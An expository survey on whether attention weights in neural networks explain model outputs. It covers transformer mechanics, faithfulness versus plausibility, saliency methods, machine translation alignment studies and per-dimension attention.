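# Attention weights as explanations: what one score per token hides and what finer scores show

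## How attention weights are computed and what it would mean for them to explain an output

Attention is a component of neural networks that process sequences, such as the words of a sentence. At each step, the network gives every token (a word or a piece of one) a positive weight, and the weights sum to 1. The network uses them to compute a weighted average of the tokens' vectors, which becomes the input to the next step. Researchers began using attention for machine translation in 2014, and since 2017 it has been central to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Because each token gets one number, the weights are easy to display as a heat map, with each word in the sentence shaded by its weight.

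People tend to read a heat map as a record of which words the network used, taking darker words to have mattered more. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) already read weights this way when they introduced the technique in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. They printed grids of weights for English sentences and their French translations, and used them to identify which English positions counted as more important for each French word. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) wrote that attention within a sentence "could yield more interpretable models" as a side benefit. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, call each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is". *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025)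 describes software that predicts which statutes apply to a legal case, and offers the weights over the case's sentences as a useful explanation of the prediction.

Not everyone accepts this. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) traces the dispute to 2019, when researchers found that they could often replace a text classifier's attention weights with quite different ones and get the same prediction. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the matter as contested. Much of the disagreement depends on what is being weighted, and explaining that requires the formulas.

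### Additive attention

Before 2014, neural translation systems used an encoder to compress the source sentence into one fixed-length vector and a decoder to write the translation from that vector. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the single vector was a bottleneck for long sentences. They instead kept one vector per source word and had the decoder compute a new mix of these vectors for each word it produced. With training sentences of up to 50 words, the change raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a human translation) from 17.82 to 26.75 on their English-to-French test set.

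The vectors come from two recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and update a running state as they go. One runs from left to right and the other from right to left. The hidden state h_t is the pair of running states at position t, joined end to end. Let s be the decoder's own state just before it produces the next word. A small network then computes an attention score for every position:

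e_t = w · tanh(W s + U h_t)

W and U are learned matrices, w is a learned vector, and tanh squeezes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. The sum inside the brackets gives additive attention its name. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights,

α_t = exp(e_t) / (exp(e_1) + … + exp(e_n)),

and the context vector, which goes on to the decoder, is the weighted sum of the hidden states:

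c = α_1 h_1 + … + α_n h_n

Suppose a decoder is translating "the man slept" into French and is about to write the article "l'". Let the scores for the three source words be 1.5, 1.0 and −1.0 (invented numbers). Their exponentials are 4.48, 2.72 and 0.37, and dividing each by their sum, 7.57, gives weights of 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05. A heat map would show "the" darkest, "man" fairly dark and "slept" almost white.

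These weights are relative. Adding 10 to all three scores would leave every weight unchanged, so a dark cell can mean a high score or just the least low one. Training also provides no correct weights to learn from. The scoring network learns with the rest of the model, solely to make the right translation more probable, and this doesn't require the weights to be readable.

### Queries, keys, values and heads

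The transformer of Vaswani and colleagues has no recurrent networks. The tokens of a sentence attend to one another directly, which is called self-attention, and a stack of layers repeats the operation. For each hidden state h_t entering a layer, the network computes a key k_t = W_K h_t and a value v_t = W_V h_t. The position that is collecting information supplies a query, q = W_Q h_i. The attention score is now a scaled dot product, and the context vector sums values where it used to sum hidden states:

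e_t = q · k_t / √d_k

c = α_1 v_1 + … + α_n v_n

The softmax in between is unchanged. In both designs, h_t is the vector at position t, e_t is its score, α_t is its weight, and c is the output of the attention mechanism.

The divisor √d_k, where d_k is the number of coordinates in a key, keeps the softmax from putting too much weight on a few tokens. If the coordinates of q and k_t are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. With 64 coordinates, the standard deviation is 8, and two scores that differ by 8 would produce weights that differ by a factor of about 3,000. Dividing the scores by 8 reduces that factor to about 2.7. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without the division, the softmax's gradients would be tiny and training would stall.

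Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called attention heads. Each head has its own W_Q, W_K and W_V, so it produces its own weights. The original model had eight heads of 64 dimensions in every attention block. It had six encoder layers with one attention block each and six decoder layers with two, so a single sentence pair yields 144 heat maps. Showing a single heat map therefore requires choosing one of them or averaging several.

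The layer joins the outputs of its heads end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix, W_O. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that this equals giving every head its own slice of W_O and adding up the results. The layer then adds the sum to the state that was already there:

new state at i = h_i + (W_O c, summed over heads)

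The first term is the residual connection, which carries h_i past attention unchanged. Even if a head at position i gives its own position a weight near zero, h_i still goes forward in full. (The original design also rescales the total, a step called layer normalisation.) The heat map shows only the weights used to compute the second term, so a pale cell on the diagonal doesn't show that the network ignored that token.

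### A weight belongs to a hidden state

The word under a shaded cell labels a position. The weight multiplies the hidden state h_t, or a value computed from it, and h_t contains information about more than that word. When Bahdanau and colleagues introduced their model, they wrote that each hidden state contains information about the whole input sequence, with a strong focus on the words near position t, and that the weight reflects the importance of that state. When they discuss their grids, they refer to the importance of positions in the sentence, which is easy to read as the importance of words.

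An example from Bahdanau and colleagues shows why this step is risky. In translating "the man" as "l'homme", the decoder needs information about the noun to choose among "le", "la", "les" and "l'". They credit the soft weights, which let the decoder draw on both "the" and "man". They may well be right, but the right-to-left network had processed "man" just before it reached "the", so the hidden state at "the" can already contain information about the noun. Weight on "the" may therefore have delivered information about "man", and the grid of weights can't show whether it did.

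Each layer of a transformer combines states that earlier layers have already combined. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) gives this repeated mixing as the reason raw attention weights are unreliable as explanations. Which tokens can contribute to a state depends partly on the direction in which the model reads. In a language model that reads from left to right, the state h_t depends only on the tokens up to t, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains. In a model that reads in both directions, h_t can depend on the entire text.

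In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much BERT, a 12-layer transformer that reads in both directions, mixes information from different tokens in its hidden states. They measured how strongly each hidden state responds to small changes in each input token and converted the responses into shares that sum to 1. The token at a position accounted for a median of 30.6% of its own state after the first layer, 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, 30% of tokens were not the largest contributor to the state at their own position.

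In an input of 50 tokens, an even split would give each token 2%, so the original token's 10.7% is still about five times an even share. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to recover the original token from the final state, and it picked the right one 93% of the time. It only had to choose among the tokens of the same input, which is easier than choosing from a whole vocabulary. Still, the result means that the label under the cell usually names the right token for the position, even though it describes the state's contents poorly. The recovery also needs the learned map. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) compared states with input vectors directly and found that they no longer matched in an interpretable way from about the eighth layer on.

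*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in left-to-right transformers, two different prompts almost surely lead to different states at the last token. Two prompts can share a state only for a vanishingly small set of parameter values, which ordinary training does not reach. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six language models, in which no two prompts had the same state. The state at one position therefore identifies the entire text so far, and a weight on the last token is, in principle, a weight on everything before it. But the theorem guarantees only that every earlier word leaves some trace, which may be faint and which later steps may not use.

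### Where the weight went, what the head copied, and what that did

Even with full knowledge of what h_t contains, the weight would not settle how much a token contributed, because the next step multiplies the context vector by further matrices. In the 2014 decoder there are four of them. One feeds the decoder's new state, two feed gates that control how much of the old state to keep, and one feeds the choice of the output word. Take any of these matrices and call it C. Since multiplication distributes over a sum,

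C c = α_1 C h_1 + … + α_n C h_n,

and the contribution of position t is α_t C h_t. The weight is one factor in it.

Suppose that in "the man slept" the states at "the" and "man" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that C is a single row, (0.1, 3). Then "the" contributes 0.59 × 0.1 = 0.06 and "man" contributes 0.36 × 3 = 1.08, about 18 times as much despite its lower attention weight. A different C could reverse the order, and the decoder applies all four such matrices to the same context vector, so one set of weights corresponds to four different sets of contributions. This problem arises because one number scales a whole vector, while later steps treat the vector's coordinates very differently. Per-dimension attention removes part of the problem by giving each coordinate its own weight.

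A heat map thus conflates three questions: which positions received the weight, what the head copied from them, and how the copied material affected the output. Elhage and colleagues show that separate matrices in a transformer head govern the first two. W_Q and W_K determine the weights, while W_V and W_O determine what the head reads from a position and how it writes the result elsewhere. W_V and W_O act on each state in the same way whatever the weights are.

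Elhage and colleagues often saw a kind of error in very small models that shows the separation. Suppose one head in a one-layer model helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The weight on "keep" depends on "keep" and on the current word, "in" or "at". Once the weight is fixed, the effect on the next word depends only on "keep". So the head must also raise the probability of the incorrect phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". A heat map for any of these phrases would shade "keep" without showing whether the head was promoting "mind", "bay" or both.

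Brunner and colleagues proved that for long inputs, many different sets of weights produce exactly the same head output. A head with 64 dimensions outputs 64 numbers, so keeping its output fixed while the weights sum to 1 imposes 65 equations. An input of 70 tokens has 70 weights, which leaves at least five independent directions in which the weights can shift without changing the output. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so there is generally some room to shift them and keep them all positive, though the room can be small, especially where one token holds nearly all the weight. The proof doesn't show that the model's own queries and keys could generate these alternative weights. It does show that on long inputs the head's output doesn't determine the weights, so two heat maps can differ in ways that have no effect downstream.

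Of the three, the effect of the copied information on the output is the hardest to read from a picture. In a one-layer, attention-only model, Elhage and colleagues could hold the attention weights fixed, which makes the next-word scores a linear function of the input tokens, so each token's contribution can be read off. Real models have many layers with other non-linear steps between them, and later layers can amplify what a head wrote, cancel it or leave it unused. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints of heads that delete information by attending mostly to the current position and writing back something close to the negative of what they read there, in which case a dark cell can mark information that is being removed.

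### Faithful and plausible explanations

Whether a heat map explains an output depends on what counts as an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that earlier work had often merged. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination. For example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a sensible-looking explanation for it may rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

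Usefulness doesn't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would make better decisions by trusting the plausible heat maps and distrusting the odd ones, even though none of the maps would show what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who need an explanation don't already know how the model reached its answer and so can only rate whether the explanation is plausible. This matters for attention because much of its appeal comes from maps that look right.

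They treat a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others, and they note that this assumes the parts contribute independently. Language often breaks that assumption (in "not bad", neither word contributes much on its own). They also warn against an all-or-nothing standard, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks and on which inputs. That seems the right question to ask about attention weights too, and it means a single failure does little to settle whether they explain a model's outputs.

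### Saliency by gradient and by leaving a word out

Researchers usually test the faithfulness of attention weights by comparing them with the results of a saliency method, which scores each input by its effect on the output. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes the main saliency methods. Let x_t be the input vector of token t before any mixing, and let f be the output of interest, such as the score of the predicted class.

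Gradient methods compute ∂f/∂x_t, the rate at which the output changes as x_t changes. The length of this gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change at position t. Its dot product with x_t, called gradient × input, estimates how much the actual token contributed. The two can differ because the output may be highly sensitive to a position whose current token contributes little. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one.

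Leave-one-out is more direct. Run the model on the full input, run it again without token t (or with x_t set to zero), and take the difference:

f(all tokens) − f(all tokens except t)

Removing each of n tokens in turn takes n + 1 runs of the model, while the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. Neither method is a ground truth. A gradient can be close to zero where the output has levelled off, and a sentence with a token missing may be so unlike the training data that the output changes for that reason alone.

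Bastings and Filippova prefer saliency methods to attention for telling a developer which input tokens mattered for a prediction. This is because saliency methods typically account for the whole path from input vectors to output, while an attention weight reflects one point along it, where the states have often already mixed information from several tokens. Bastings and Filippova accept that attention may still be worth studying, and that it may serve as an explanation for other users with other aims.

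There is still no settled way to choose among saliency methods. One common test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and measures how well the original output is preserved. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this test is biased, because a method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text and can get a better grade for that alone. They rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words. They then tested whether the words each method scored highly were enough to reproduce the output, and no method did best overall on Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, two open language models from 2024.

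## Attention maps read as word alignments in machine translation

Translation offers an external standard that saliency tests lack. A bilingual person can mark which source word each translated word corresponds to, and researchers can check an attention map against this record, called a word alignment. By 2014, the field had been making word alignments for about two decades because statistical translation systems depended on them.

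*Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (Li, 2022) describes how translation systems used word alignments. A program aligned the words in a large collection of sentence pairs and counted which phrases matched, and the resulting tables supplied the pieces of new translations. A word can align with several words or with none. German "übermorgen", for example, corresponds to four English words, "the day after tomorrow". The alignment programs GIZA++ (2003) and fast-align (2013) learn without hand-made alignments. GIZA++ repeatedly aligns the sentences using its current estimates of which words translate which, then uses those alignments to improve the estimates. Both programs work on pairs of finished sentences, whereas a decoder computes its attention weights while it is still producing the translation.

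### The pictures of 2014

Bahdanau and colleagues used the terms of this older work for their weights. They called the scoring network an alignment model and described α as the probability that a French word is a translation of a given English word. They printed four grids of weights, one for each sentence, with lighter cells for higher weights. They chose one of the sentences themselves and drew the other three at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown words.

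Most of the light cells in the attention map lie along the diagonal because English and French have similar word order. Cells off the diagonal show where the order differs. In the translation of "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weight for "zone" falls on "Area", skipping two words, and the weights for the next two French words move back to "Economic" and then "European". The network learned this reordering from translation alone, since its training included no alignments. The soft weights also handled phrases of different lengths, for which older systems had to map some words to an empty slot.

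The grids persuaded people because anyone with some French could check them by eye and see that the alignments were right. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, though, this check tests only whether the grids are plausible, not whether they are faithful, and four sentences are a small sample even for judging plausibility.

### Counting the matches

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention with alignment on a larger scale. They used recurrent translation systems from the University of Edinburgh that translate in both directions between English and German, Czech or Russian. They ran fast-align on each system's input and output and computed two scores. The match score is the share of output words whose highest attention weight is on the source word fast-align linked to them. The probability-mass score adds up the attention weight on the source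 words fast-align linked. In the earlier example, "the man slept", "the" had a weight of 0.59 for "l'". If fast-align linked the two, "l'" would count as a match and contribute a mass of 0.59.

In five directions, the match score ranged from 72.5% to 78.0% and the mass from 59.7% to 65.0%. From German to English, they were 14.9% and 16.0%. Koehn and Knowles looked at a map from that system and found that every point seemed to be off by one position, but the translation was good. They wrote that they had no intuitive explanation.

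Errors in fast-align's alignments may explain some of the mismatch in the other five directions. They can hardly explain the German-to-English result, because the same program's alignments matched attention 77.2% of the time from English to German.

Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, used human alignments of 508 German–English sentence pairs instead. The standard measure for such a comparison is the alignment error rate. Let A be the set of links under test, S the links that annotators marked as sure, and P all the links they accepted, whether sure or merely possible. Then

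error rate = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|),

which is 0 for a perfect alignment. To get links from attention, Ghader and Monz paired each English word with the German word that had the highest weight.

One study compared two German-to-English translation systems. The simpler one computes its attention weights at each step without any record of where earlier weights fell. The other feeds the output of each attention step back into the decoder. The simpler system had an alignment error rate of 0.60 and the one with feedback 0.37, against 0.31 for GIZA++. The system with feedback also translated the same sentences better, with a BLEU score of 27.18 against 23.85. However, the results for separate word classes don't support the idea that attention should follow alignment as closely as possible.

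### Why the weights for verbs stray

For each English word, Ghader and Monz computed an attention loss, the cross-entropy between the human alignment and the attention weights. If annotators linked the word to a single German word, the loss is −log α, where α is the attention weight on that German word, so it grows as weight moves to other words. They also computed a prediction loss, which grows as the system gives the correct English word a lower probability.

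Verbs had almost twice the attention loss of nouns but a lower prediction loss. Nouns had 68% of their attention weight on the aligned words, compared with 49% for verbs. Annotators linked nouns to 1.1 source words on average and verbs to 1.2, so the number of links doesn't explain the gap.

Ghader and Monz then parsed the German sentences to see which other words received the weight outside the aligned word. For verbs, 16% of that weight fell on adverbs and negation, and 9% each on auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects. A translator would consult these words too. German "aufgeben" means "post" when the object is a letter and "give up" when it is smoking, and the subject determines whether to write "gives" or "give". A correct alignment links the English verb to "aufgeben" but not to the object, even though the choice of verb depends on it. Koehn and Knowles make the same point about subjects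 and objects. Weight outside the aligned word can therefore be part of translating well, and counting it as an error assumes that attention is supposed to be an alignment.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. Verbs may be easier to predict for other reasons, for instance because the English written so far narrows the choice. Ghader and Monz did not move the weight back onto the aligned word to see whether verb predictions got worse. The closest test is in earlier work they cite, where researchers trained attention to imitate alignments. This helped a lot on e-commerce text full of product names but little on ordinary text, which fits the difference between nouns and verbs. Ghader and Monz also found that punctuation received 14% of the stray weight for verbs, 16% for nouns and 28% for conjunctions, which fits less well. A comma may mark a clause boundary, but it seems unlikely to help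 that often in choosing a noun.

### The map that was off by one

Two factors could produce a shifted attention map. First, each hidden state carries information from its neighbours, as Koehn and Knowles mention, so a state one position away from the aligned word can contain the information the decoder needs. Second, training rewards only correct translations, so a decoder is not penalized for always using the neighbouring state.

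This would explain why the translation was good, but not why only one of the six directions was affected. The other five systems also mixed information between neighbours, and their maps mostly lined up.

The other property is that the decoder computes the weights for a word before choosing the word. *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two translations of one sentence that are identical up to some point, where their next words correspond to different source words. The weights at that step are the same for both translations, so the map must be wrong for at least one of them.

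Their remedy was to read the weights one step later, when the word has become the decoder's input. They tested this on transformers, averaging the heads within a layer and using a suitable layer for each way of reading the weights. The table gives the alignment error rate for each method in percent.

| Direction | Read as the word is produced | Read one step later | GIZA++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 33.3 | 20.9 | 18.8 |
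| English to German | 36.5 | 25.7 | 19.6 |
| French to English | 27.5 | 17.1 | 7.1 |
| English to French | 23.6 | 16.1 | 7.2 |
| Romanian to English | 33.6 | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| English to Romanian | 35.1 | 26.0 | 28.7 |

Both readings use the same model and weights. Changing only which layer is read and how its rows are paired with words lowers the error by 6 to 13 points.

With the later reading, the German-to-English error was 20.9% at layer 3 but 81.5% at layer 6. The lower layers put their weight on the source of the word just written, while layer 5 works best for the word about to be written. Reading either kind of layer at the wrong step shifts the map by one row and gives an error about as large as the mismatch Koehn and Knowles found. Averaging all six layers mixes the two kinds and gave the later reading an error of 54.7%.

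Chen and colleagues also trained small networks to identify the decoder's input and output words from its states, choosing among the words of the same sentence. The networks recovered the input word more than 98% of the time at every layer, but the output word at most 83.5% of the time. The state that sets the weights thus contains more information about the previous word than about the next one.

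Timing shifts a map along the translation, and mixing between neighbours shifts it along the source. Where word order is the same in both languages, the two shifts look alike, because moving a diagonal down by one row gives the same picture as moving it sideways by one column. They differ where the order changes, as when "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne". When producing "économique", a decoder whose weights lag one word behind would put its weight on "Area", while a decoder that always drew on the state to the left of the right word would put it on "European". Koehn and Knowles did not report this kind of comparison.

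Timing can't be the whole explanation either, since all six of their systems computed weights before choosing the word. In a transformer, layer 3 can attend to the source of the previous word because layer 5 attends to the source of the next, but these recurrent decoders have only one attention step per word. If their weights lag behind, the information about the next word probably comes from the neighbouring state. The most likely explanation is therefore that timing weakens the match between a row of weights and its word, while mixing between neighbouring states preserves translation quality.

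Why this happened from German to English remains unclear. The better of Ghader and Monz's systems translated in the same direction with an error rate of 0.37, so the language pair alone does not cause it. Koehn and Knowles had also seen an equally large divergence with other data, so it was not specific to one training set.

### A wrong alignment can be a right account of the model

The weights at the next step give the best alignments because the decoder has already written the word. For the same reason, they can't explain why the model chose that word, since they played no part in the choice. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) raise this objection in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*. They argue that a low alignment error rate in that setting shows how closely the decoder's state for a word resembles the encoder's state for its source word, and reveals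 little about what influenced the output.

A word alignment depends only on the two sentences, so it would be the same whether a person or another model had written the translation, while an explanation concerns what one model did on one occasion. The usual test increases this difference, because researchers feed the human reference translation through the decoder and score the attention weights for its words, whether or not the model would have chosen them.

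Ferrando and Costa-jussà's main finding is the opposite case, a wrong alignment that describes the model correctly. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) had described attention weights as often erratic and significantly different from alignments. To look for a pattern in the errors, Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained a German-to-English transformer and tested it on the same 508 sentence pairs that Ghader and Monz had used. In the layer with the best alignments, 60.6% of the errors involved an English word that had its highest weight on the German full stop or the end-of-sentence token.

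The explanation is that the end-of-sentence token's value vector had a length close to zero in every head. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head can't give every token a low weight, but it can put most of the weight on a token whose value vector is almost zero. If that token gets 0.9, the source words share the remaining 0.1, and little of the German sentence reaches the decoder. The residual connection still carries forward the decoder's own state, which reflects the English written so far. In all five training runs, which had different random starting points, the model ended up with such a token. It was the full stop in one run and the end-of-sentence token in the others.

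To test whether the decoder relies on the English already written at these points, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added slight random noise to the input vectors, first on the German side, then on the English side, and measured how much the probability of each word varied. In a sentence containing "ladies and gentlemen", the probability of "gentlemen" depended heavily on the preceding English, and gradients showed that most of this influence came from "ladies". The attention weights for "gentlemen", however, fell largely on the closing tokens. Across the whole test set, prepositions and similar words, which depend strongly on context, had more than half their weight on those tokens 49.1% of the time. For numbers, which a translator has to copy from the source, the figure was 6.8%.

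The attention map therefore misaligns the words, but a reader who also has the value vectors can see how little the decoder took from the source. Someone with only the heat map would conclude that the full stop mattered a great deal. A method from 2020 guards against this mistake by multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it scales. The full title of Ferrando and Costa-jussà's paper says that attention weights "largely explain model predictions", which seems too strong. The weights show that the source contributed little to "gentlemen", but Ferrando and Costa-jussà needed gradients to find that "ladies" contributed instead. Their evidence linking the closing tokens to the English context also comes from only one sentence worked through in detail and averages by word class.

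The weight that Ghader and Monz found on punctuation may be an earlier form of the same behaviour, though their recurrent systems had no separate value vectors to shrink. The two studies found different patterns for nouns and verbs. In the transformer, nouns had most of their weight on the closing tokens 24% of the time and verbs only 12.4%, whereas in the recurrent system attention was closer to the alignment for nouns than for verbs. The studies used different measures, but there seems to be no general rule that attention is an alignment for nouns and something else for verbs.

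When Ferrando and Costa-jussà set the weights on the closing tokens to zero and took the next highest weight, the error rate fell from 47.7% to 39.3%. The remaining weights contained some alignment information but were too small to stand out on a heat map.

### Translation by language models

The models discussed so far have an attention step that covers only the source sentence. A language model processes the instruction, the source and the translation so far as one sequence, so its attention weight is split among all of them. In *AlignAtt4LLM*, Fuxa and Macháček (2026) built a live speech translation system on Gemma 4, an open language model from Google, and measured this split. On average, 17% of the weight went to the source text and 81% to the rest of the prompt, including the translation already accepted.

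A few heads still show word alignments. Fuxa and Macháček scored each of the model's 336 heads by how often its highest source weight fell on the aligned word, and kept the best eight for each language pair. Together, those eight identified the aligned word 90.4% of the time for German, 91.9% for Italian and 93.5% for Chinese, while averaging all the heads gave 65.8% to 68.5%. The reference alignments came from another language model, GPT-5-mini, so these figures measure agreement between models.

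Their system uses the map to decide when to wait. It drafts a few words ahead and discards the draft from the first word whose weight peaks too far beyond what the speaker has finished saying. This works as long as the map is a usable alignment, even if it explains nothing. The alignment doesn't have to be very good either. In a test on German, using all 336 heads gave almost the same translation quality (0.885 against 0.879 on an automatic measure), with somewhat more delay.

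Fuxa and Macháček borrowed their scoring method from *Token Alignment Heads* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether alignment heads matter to the translation itself. Every language model in the study had a small set of these heads, and the set was largely the same across language pairs. Removing them sharply reduced translation quality, while removing random other heads had little effect. This is better evidence than any map because it comes from changing the model and observing the result. It shows that the heads matter, but it doesn't isolate the alignment shown in their maps, because removing a head also removes the other things it does.

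It is less clear how specific the heads are to translation. Liu and colleagues report that removing them hurts translation disproportionately and has varied effects on other multilingual tasks. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) took the heads with the largest measured effect on translation and replaced their outputs with averages. The models then also got worse at judging whether sentences were grammatical and at answering multiple-choice questions within one language. The two studies chose their heads by different criteria, so both results can be true.

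Choosing heads by their effect has become the more common approach. *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) first identified the heads that causally affect translation, then examined where their attention weight falls. Some of these heads concentrate on source-language words. In *Translation Heads* (2026), Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues used no attention maps. They gave models a prompt with five example translations, then a corrupted version whose examples either mixed several languages or were in the right language but had unrelated meanings. They inserted one head's average output from intact prompts into the corrupted run and measured how far this restored the probability of the correct next token.

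Across 20 translation directions, only 5 to 10 heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total. The heads that restored the target language were mostly different from those that restored the meaning. Lasnier and colleagues took about 1% of the model's heads for each kind and added their average outputs to a prompt without instructions or examples. The model then translated about as well as it did when told to translate. Part of what these heads supply is the choice of output language, which an alignment grid can't show because it only records correspondences between words.

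## One score per dimension in translation and sentence encoding

Ordinary attention gives each pair of words one weight, so an alignment grid has one cell per pair. At each step, this weight multiplies every coordinate of a word's hidden state. Choi, Cho and Bengio (2018) call this temporal attention. In *Fine-Grained Attention Mechanism for Neural Machine Translation*, they replaced it with attention that gives each coordinate its own weight. Cho and Bengio had helped introduce ordinary attention four years earlier.

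They reasoned that a word's vector can resemble one group of words in some dimensions and a different group in others, and that the sentence determines which resemblance matters. A single weight scales every dimension by the same amount. Separate weights might let attention pick out one of several possible interpretations of a word.

### A separate softmax in every dimension

Write h_t[d] for coordinate d of the hidden state at position t. In the ordinary version, the scoring network ends with a learned vector w, which turns its hidden layer into one score per token. Choi and colleagues replaced that vector with a matrix M, so the network outputs a whole list of scores for each token:

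e_t = M tanh(W s + U h_t + R y)

Here s is the decoder's state, as before, and y is the vector of the word it has just written, which some earlier systems had already added. The softmax then runs over the tokens separately in each dimension,

α_t[d] = exp(e_t[d]) / (exp(e_1[d]) + … + exp(e_n[d])),

and the weights multiply the states coordinate by coordinate:

c[d] = α_1[d] h_1[d] + … + α_n[d] h_n[d]

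Each hidden state in the model has 2,000 coordinates. For a source sentence of 20 tokens, the decoder therefore uses 40,000 weights instead of 20 to write one word. The scoring network's hidden layer also has 2,000 units, so its final step grows from 2,000 parameters to 4 million. The whole model grows by about 3.5%.

The weights in each dimension sum to 1 over the tokens, so attention can change how much each token contributes to a dimension but can't switch that dimension off for the whole sentence, as a per-dimension gate could. A token's weights don't have to sum to 1 across dimensions, so a token can have a high weight in all 2,000 dimensions, in a few or in none.

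### Two different context vectors, one heat map

A two-word example shows what the extra weights make possible. Choi and colleagues don't give it, but it follows directly from their formulas. Let the hidden states be (2, 0) and (0, 2). With ordinary weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the context vector is (1, 1). Now let the first word have weights (0.9, 0.1) and the second (0.1, 0.9). In each dimension the two weights still sum to 1, and the context vector is

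(0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0, 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2) = (1.8, 1.8).

Attention with one weight per word cannot produce (1.8, 1.8). With weights α and 1 − α, the context vector is (2α, 2 − 2α), whose coordinates always sum to 2, not 3.6. Ordinary attention can only produce points on the straight line between the two states, while per-dimension attention can produce any point in the square with opposite corners (0, 0) and (2, 2).

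Drawing a heat map with one cell per word requires averaging each word's weights over the dimensions. Both words then get 0.5, as in the ordinary case. Swapping the two words' weights gives a context vector of (0.2, 0.2), but both averages stay at 0.5. The map is therefore the same for three context vectors that a decoder could treat very differently.

The full set of four weights is more informative, but it still doesn't give each word's contribution to the next step. When the matrix C from the earlier example, the single row (0.1, 3), is applied to (1.8, 1.8), the first word contributes 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18 and the second contributes 3 × 1.8 = 5.4. Each word also has a weight of 0.1 that has no effect, because it multiplies a zero.

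### How much translation improved

Choi and colleagues trained systems to translate from English into German and Finnish. The fair comparison is between two systems that both feed the previous word to the scoring network and differ only in the number of scores. A comparison with the plain 2014 design would include the effect of that extra input. They repeated the comparison after adding contextualization, an earlier technique that adjusts each word's vector using an average computed over the whole sentence. The table gives BLEU scores on the test sets.

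| Into | Contextualization | Search | One score per token | One score per dimension | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | no | greedy | 19.15 | 20.49 | 1.34 |
| German | no | beam | 21.41 | 22.50 | 1.09 |
| German | yes | greedy | 20.96 | 22.37 | 1.41 |
| German | yes | beam | 23.25 | 23.74 | 0.49 |
| Finnish | no | greedy | 7.38 | 8.33 | 0.95 |
| Finnish | no | beam | 8.91 | 9.32 | 0.41 |
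| Finnish | yes | greedy | 8.67 | 9.02 | 0.35 |
| Finnish | yes | beam | 10.01 | 10.20 | 0.19 |

Greedy search takes the most probable word at each step. Beam search keeps several of the best partial translations, here 12, so it can recover from a poor early choice. In their introduction, Choi and colleagues report an improvement of up to 1.4 BLEU, but a gain that large occurs in only one row, with greedy search and contextualization. With beam search, which they describe as their method for producing translations, the gain ranges from 0.19 to 1.09 and is smaller than with greedy search in every pair of rows. Some of the gain from per-dimension attention may therefore come from avoiding poor word choices at individual steps, which beam search partly makes up for on its own.

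The size of the gain is also uncertain. For German with beam search and no contextualization, it was 1.09 on the test set but only 0.23 on the development set. For Finnish with contextualization, it was 0.19 on the test set and 0.95 on the development set. Choi and colleagues report no repeated training runs that would show how much of this variation is noise. The evidence that there is a gain is stronger, since per-dimension attention scored higher in all four pairs of models, on both sets and with both kinds of search. Choi and colleagues did not test whether adding the same 4 million parameters elsewhere would have helped as much.

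Translating the German test set of 2,169 sentences without contextualization took 2,902 seconds, up 14% from 2,546. In the other three comparisons, the increase was between 4.5% and 9.5%.

### The same idea in a sentence encoder

Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2017) had already made the same change to additive attention in *DiSAN*, replacing the scoring vector with a matrix. They called the result multi-dimensional attention. Their Directional Self-Attention Network encodes a sentence as one vector without recurrence and uses this attention twice. First, each token attends separately to the tokens before it and the tokens after it, with one weight per dimension for each pair. Then a pooling step gives each token another weight per dimension and sums the weighted tokens into the sentence vector.

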